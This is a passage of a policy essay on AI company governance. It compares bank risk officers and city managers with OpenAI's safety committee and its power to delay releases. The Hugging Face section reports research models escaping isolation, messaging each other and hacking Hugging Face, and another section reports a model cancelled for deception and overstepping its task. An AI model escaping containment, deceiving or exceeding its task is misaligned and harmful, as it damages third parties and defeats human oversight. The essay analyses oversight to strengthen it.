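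The effect on the remaining staff could outweigh any improvement in formal reporting lines. In the earlier example, three people each passed on 80% of the warnings they received, and 51% reached the board. If the head of safety reports straight to the directors, bypassing the chief executive, the share rises to 64% (0.8²). But if fear leads the team leader and the head of safety to each pass on only 60%, the board hears 36% of the warnings, less than when every warning went through the chief executive.

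Outside assessors face the same difficulty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic committed to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's and has begun working with some. These evaluators can read documents and run tests, but they will often depend on an employee to tell them which ones are worth their time.

### Evidence from banks

Banks provide the best evidence on whether a risk officer's level of authority matters. Like AI companies, they can make money for years by taking risks that end in disaster, and most large banks have a chief risk officer who is supposed to restrain the people taking those risks.

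*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) studied 72 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and used a six-part index to score how strong and independent each one's risk management was. Some parts measured the risk officer's standing, such as whether the officer was one of the five best-paid executives and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The others covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its members had banking experience. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

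Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* that, between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, including board independence, mostly had no significant relationship with performance, and some had a negative one. This suggests that an independent board may not be enough.

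Neither study proves that the reporting line or the officer's standing made the banks safer. A cautious bank is more likely to give its risk officer high pay and access to the board, and would probably have lost less in the crisis anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced the problem by relating each year's risk to the previous year's index, but a bank's caution can last for decades. Both studies also mainly measure outcomes for the banks and their shareholders. An AI company's worst accidents could mostly harm other people, which would give its executives less reason than bankers have to listen to a risk officer.

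A risk officer without protection can lose his job after raising concerns. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told Parliament in 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast, and that the chief executive, James Crosby, had then dismissed him. His replacement came from sales and had never managed risk. HBOS denied that his warnings were the reason, and KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, investigated and rejected his claims. The British government had to rescue HBOS in 2008, four years after Moore lost his job.

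Bank regulators have since adopted rules that resemble a city's treatment of its auditor. The Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large American bank holding company to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommends in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) that a bank dismiss this officer only with the approval of the board or its risk committee. It also recommends that the bank announce the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

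AI companies could copy the Basel recommendation almost word for word, and it fits cases like Korbak's better than a ban on dismissal would. The company can still remove someone who leaks secrets or does poor work, but it must defend the decision to people outside management. But rules alone are not enough. Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, despite the Federal Reserve's requirement, and collapsed the following March.

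### A profession outside the company

City managers have little job security, but they belong to a profession with its own code of ethics. Their association, ICMA, was founded in 1914 and adopted the code in 1924. It investigates complaints against members and can publicly censure or expel them. It can't stop anyone from working as a manager, because the job requires no licence, but the next council can easily find out about a public censure. A manager whose council wants something improper can therefore refuse by citing a rule the whole profession shares.

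City attorneys have stronger support because they do need a licence. A lawyer who helps a client commit fraud can lose the right to practise anywhere in the state. Since 2003, a federal rule has also required lawyers who represent companies listed in the United States to report evidence of a serious legal violation to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If they don't get an appropriate response, they must take the evidence to the board or one of its committees.

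Safety staff at AI companies have no comparably strong professional body. Some belong to the Association for Computing Machinery, which has a code of ethics for computing professionals, but an AI company can hire people without asking whether they are members or have read the code. No professional body can discipline a researcher who signs a misleading test result, or publicly defend one who refuses to sign. California's whistleblower law gives some safety staff a right to report danger but doesn't oblige them to.

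City managers often negotiate severance pay of six months or more before they take the job, so being dismissed for an honest report need not leave them without an income. Safety researchers receive much of their pay in shares that they earn over several years, and they usually lose any they have not yet earned if the company dismisses them. OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and threaten to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused, but it dropped the practice in May 2024 after journalists reported it. A board that wanted frank advice could promise the heads of its testing teams severance pay, and let them keep shares due in the next year if management dismissed them without the board's approval.

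Safety staff could start with a short code. It might forbid members to approve test results they believe are misleading, and require them to tell the board if management overrules them on a catastrophic risk. Licensing would be premature because experts still disagree about how to test for many of the dangers. The companies that employ most of the members might also gain too much influence over the code.

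A profession protects its members best when they can find work elsewhere. A city manager who loses a job for being honest can apply to thousands of other cities. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and the others may not want to hire someone known for delaying a release. Safety researchers can also work at groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but these groups need the companies' permission to examine unreleased models, so a researcher who moves to one may have to ask a former employer for access.

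## Deciding single cases: the power to stop a release

A city council rarely needs to dismiss its manager to stop something it dislikes, because the manager can't do many important things without the council's vote. The manager proposes a budget but can't spend money the council hasn't appropriated. Most cities let the manager sign small contracts but require a council vote above a set amount. Only the council can pass an ordinance. A council that thinks a proposed bridge is unsafe can refuse to fund it.

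Company boards also vote on single decisions. Delaware law requires directors to approve a merger or an issue of new shares, and most boards approve the annual budget and the largest contracts, but few vote on individual products. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on an early version of OpenAI's safety framework, welcomed the board's right to overrule management. It said that leading AI companies rarely give their boards any specific power besides the power to remove the chief executive.

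The closest equivalent to a council's vote on a bridge would be a board's vote on each large training run, the months of computing that produce a new model. A run has a definite start and uses a large share of the company's computing power, so it would be an obvious item for the board to approve. At OpenAI, the directors' clearest power over a single case comes later, when the company wants to release the finished model.

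### What the California agreement gives the committee

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General allows the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is below the danger thresholds in the company's own framework. In the earlier example of a model that scored 56% against a threshold of 60%, the committee could still have required the two months of extra protections.

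The agreement also promises a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt, under which a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. If a release needs approval, it waits until the committee agrees, so it would be held up if busy directors hadn't finished reading the test results. OpenAI has not published the contract (Not For Private Gain, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how the right works.

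On safety and security questions, committee members may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' money "or any other interest". On paper, the committee could accept any commercial loss to avoid a danger. But an executive can argue against delay without mentioning profit, by pointing to patients who would benefit from a better model or to a less careful competitor about to take the lead. The rule also applies only to questions that count as safety or security, and OpenAI has not publicly explained which questions do. For example, a launch schedule that leaves three days for testing might look like an ordinary business decision.

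The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the directors regularly receive, and any further safety information they get. The chair can't use these rights to learn anything that management has kept from the directors.

The resources clause requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, which makes the clause stronger than it first appears. The committee could ask for full-time analysts or computing time to repeat an important test. However, the whole Foundation board makes the final decision, and most of its members also sit on the board of the company that would have to pay.

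The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement does not require the attorney general's consent.

### The members

When OpenAI's board created its safety committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations, and the four directors who led it included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own safety decisions. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent and could delay a release. Altman was no longer listed as a member. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman,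 a former general counsel of Sony.

Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded a nonprofit that studies it. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He advises the federal government's centre for testing AI models, but will take no part there in model evaluations or matters concerning OpenAI. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who all sit on the company's board, are still members, he and Kolter would need support from at least one of them to win a vote.

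In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, figures he described as rough expressions of his own beliefs. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

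Christiano mainly worries that AI systems that do AI research could make progress extremely fast, and that training that rewards systems for results could lead them to seek power and hide what they have done. Either could cause a disaster inside a company before it released anything, so the power to halt a release would do little to reduce the danger that persuaded him to join.

### Two requested delays

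Kolter testified in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that many other times its requests for more data had held up a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the transcript. OpenAI has not disclosed which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. There is no public record of the committee permanently blocking a release.

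Two delays are better evidence of the committee's power than a written rule that has never been used, but management's lack of resistance is hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee's judgment, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that did the company little harm. A better test would be a long delay to an important model while a competitor was about to launch.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision, but it isn't clear whether the committee had any part in it. Management may have cancelled the release because it expected the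 committee to refuse, or equally because the model was bad, in which case it would have made the same choice without a committee.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The comparison with cities supports him, because a council voting on a new apartment block is judging somebody else's building. OpenAI's committee judges the product of a company that the Foundation controls and partly owns, so it is more like a committee of the developer's own board than a council.

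### The attack on Hugging Face

The committee's power over releases was of little use in OpenAI's most serious known safety failure, which involved models the company did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was training several such research models in May and June. It had meant to keep many of them offline and separate from one another, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May. When an internal system crashed in early July, the people who dealt with the crash did not understand its significance, so they repaired the system and testing resumed.

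During a test of hacking ability, the models got online again. They looked for answers on other companies' computers and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents had taken part, each a copy of a model working on its own task.

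Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI already had a monitoring system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

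The committee had no pending release to halt. The important decisions were to let the test continue in June and to restart testing in July, and employees made both within days. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation, which may improve the next set of rules but came too late to help Hugging Face.

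Members of Congress also questioned OpenAI. On 31 July Ogles (2026), who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Altman about the limits of safety guardrails and the security of testing environments. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote to ask OpenAI for its records of the models' activity, and called for hearings and a full investigation. OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by pointing to already public reports, including an independent one by METR and Redwood Research. In a second letter, Casar's office called the reply insufficient because the company had still not released the records. A member of Congress can't compel an answer by letter, whereas a council under the model charter can order its own city's staff to testify.

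### Does the power cover training and internal use?

The California agreement can be read in two ways. It gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and the committee's approval right covers the company's actions in the same area. Development ordinarily includes training and testing, so on one reading, restarting a test after models had escaped from it was a safety decision that needed the committee's approval. The committee could also have used its power to require safeguards to insist on monitoring every internal test.

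The narrower reading relies on other words in the same clauses. The approval right is supposed to be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring, and in 2024 OpenAI described that practice mainly in terms of releases. Management briefed the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee could delay those releases. The clause on safeguards also gives halting a release as the furthest step the committee can take. Stopping a training run that has already cost a lot of money could be a more drastic step, and the agreement does not mention it.

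The broader reading seems better, because the word "development" would otherwise add very little. But a committee that had to argue about its authority during an emergency would probably act too late. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract, or by amending it to say plainly that the committee can halt training and internal use.

OpenAI's policies already treat danger before release as a separate problem. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the highest danger level, "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it. As with releases, management decides and the committee oversees. But the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with California and European law, largely covers models released to outsiders, according to Not For Private Gain. California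 can penalise OpenAI for violating this narrower framework, so the company faces less legal pressure over the period before release, when the Hugging Face attack happened.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Not For Private Gain says that run restarted on 28 August, before OpenAI had updated its framework to specify safeguards for a Critical model.

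A restart like that is well suited to a vote by directors. The run had been on hold for weeks, so the committee had time to read the evidence, and a mistake could have had very serious consequences. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind. If the committee had to approve that documentation first, its members would have something definite to accept or reject, as a council does when it votes on a contract.

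Many internal decisions must be made too quickly for a committee of directors to meet. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The committee could instead approve the rules in advance, decide who may stop a run, and reserve for itself the decision to restart one after a serious escape.

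### Can part-time directors judge a model?

Critics doubt that the committee can do this work. Its members are part-time, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. In the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the other directors agree, the committee may be reluctant to challenge the company's experts.

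Even Kolter and Christiano, who know the subject well, can't inspect a model by reading about it. A release decision may depend on thousands of test results and judgments about how hard the testers tried. The company's leaders also brief the committee, so its members may hear the case for release from the people who want it.

City councils face a milder version of this problem. Few council members could check an engineer's calculations for a bridge, but they can ask whether an independent engineer has checked them, and refuse to vote until one has. Some large cities also give the council budget analysts who don't work for the manager. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee already uses questions in this way, since its requests for data caused more delays than its formal requests.

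The criticism therefore supports giving staff to the committee more than it supports taking away its power. The company has to provide the resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and five or ten full-time analysts would cost it very little. The analysts could read the raw test results, meet the outside assessors who now work inside OpenAI, and tell the committee which of management's claims they could not confirm. They should answer to the committee, because otherwise management would control this source of information too.

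The committee also has to want to hear from people who disagree with management. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, addressed their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two advisory groups. The committee has the right to approve actions "relating to safety and security", but the agreement doesn't specify whether dismissing safety staff counts as one.

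### Why a delay costs less than a dismissal

Halting a release does a company much less harm than dismissing its chief executive. Customers wait a few weeks for a product they have never used, and the company loses some sales. Researchers are unlikely to leave for a competitor over one delay. The directors can also reverse the decision at their next meeting if new tests are reassuring, and they don't have to accuse anybody of dishonesty.

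In the earlier calculation, a board that knew about a shortened test dismissed the executive only 0.7% of the time when dismissal cost the company $1 billion. If a delay cost $50 million and would prevent the same harm, a board that weighed costs in the same way would order the delay 78% of the time. OpenAI's committee should order it even more often, because it isn't allowed to count the company's lost revenue.

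But a veto does little to deter an executive from trying. In that example, the executive gained $10 million by shortening the test, and the board had an even chance of finding out. If the committee has the same chance of finding out before the release, and then acts 78% of the time, it stops 39% of these releases. An executive whose release is stopped merely fails to gain the $10 million, so the attempt is still worth about $6 million on average. Getting caught would have to cost the executive about $15 million to remove the temptation. The board could cut the executive's pay, or the committee could demand a complete new round of tests, so that skipping part of a test risks a longer delay than finishing it.

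The committee must also learn about the problem before the release, whereas a board can dismiss somebody for a breach it discovers a year later. A veto still depends on stronger powers to enforce it. If a chief executive released a model against the committee's decision, the Foundation would have to go to court, replace the company's directors or press them to dismiss the chief executive. If the committee halted every major release for months, employees and investors might eventually react as they did in November 2023.

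Approving a release has a drawback too, because the chief executive can then share the blame with the board if something goes wrong. Councils accept this when they vote on contracts, but they vote in public, so residents can see who supported a project that failed. OpenAI's committee votes in private. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority. The company could publish each decision with a short explanation once the model was out, omitting details that would help an attacker.

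### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's published policy gives no committee a comparable right to approve releases. Under the July 2026 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make most decisions, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of them afterwards.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who can stop a release | The committee, without a vote of the company's board | A majority of the whole board, under its general legal authority |
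| When directors must approve | Unclear, because the contract is private | When the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies already pose |
| Decisions during development | The committee oversees them, but may not be able to stop training | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant ones |

If the trust has filled all its seats, the four directors it elects could outvote the other three to stop a release. They would have to do so in a meeting with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who both sit on the board. Kolter and Christiano can refuse a release in a committee that doesn't include Altman. The trustees who elect the four directors have no general power over releases, but they share the board's right to approve the exceptional cases.

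Anthropic's policy is clearer about development, since it makes a named officer responsible for approving decisions before a model is finished. That matters because Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems during tests, as Axios reported in August. But the chief executive may be able to replace that officer. Anthropic could combine the two companies' better features by requiring a committee of the trust's directors to approve large training runs as well as releases, and having the officer report to that committee.
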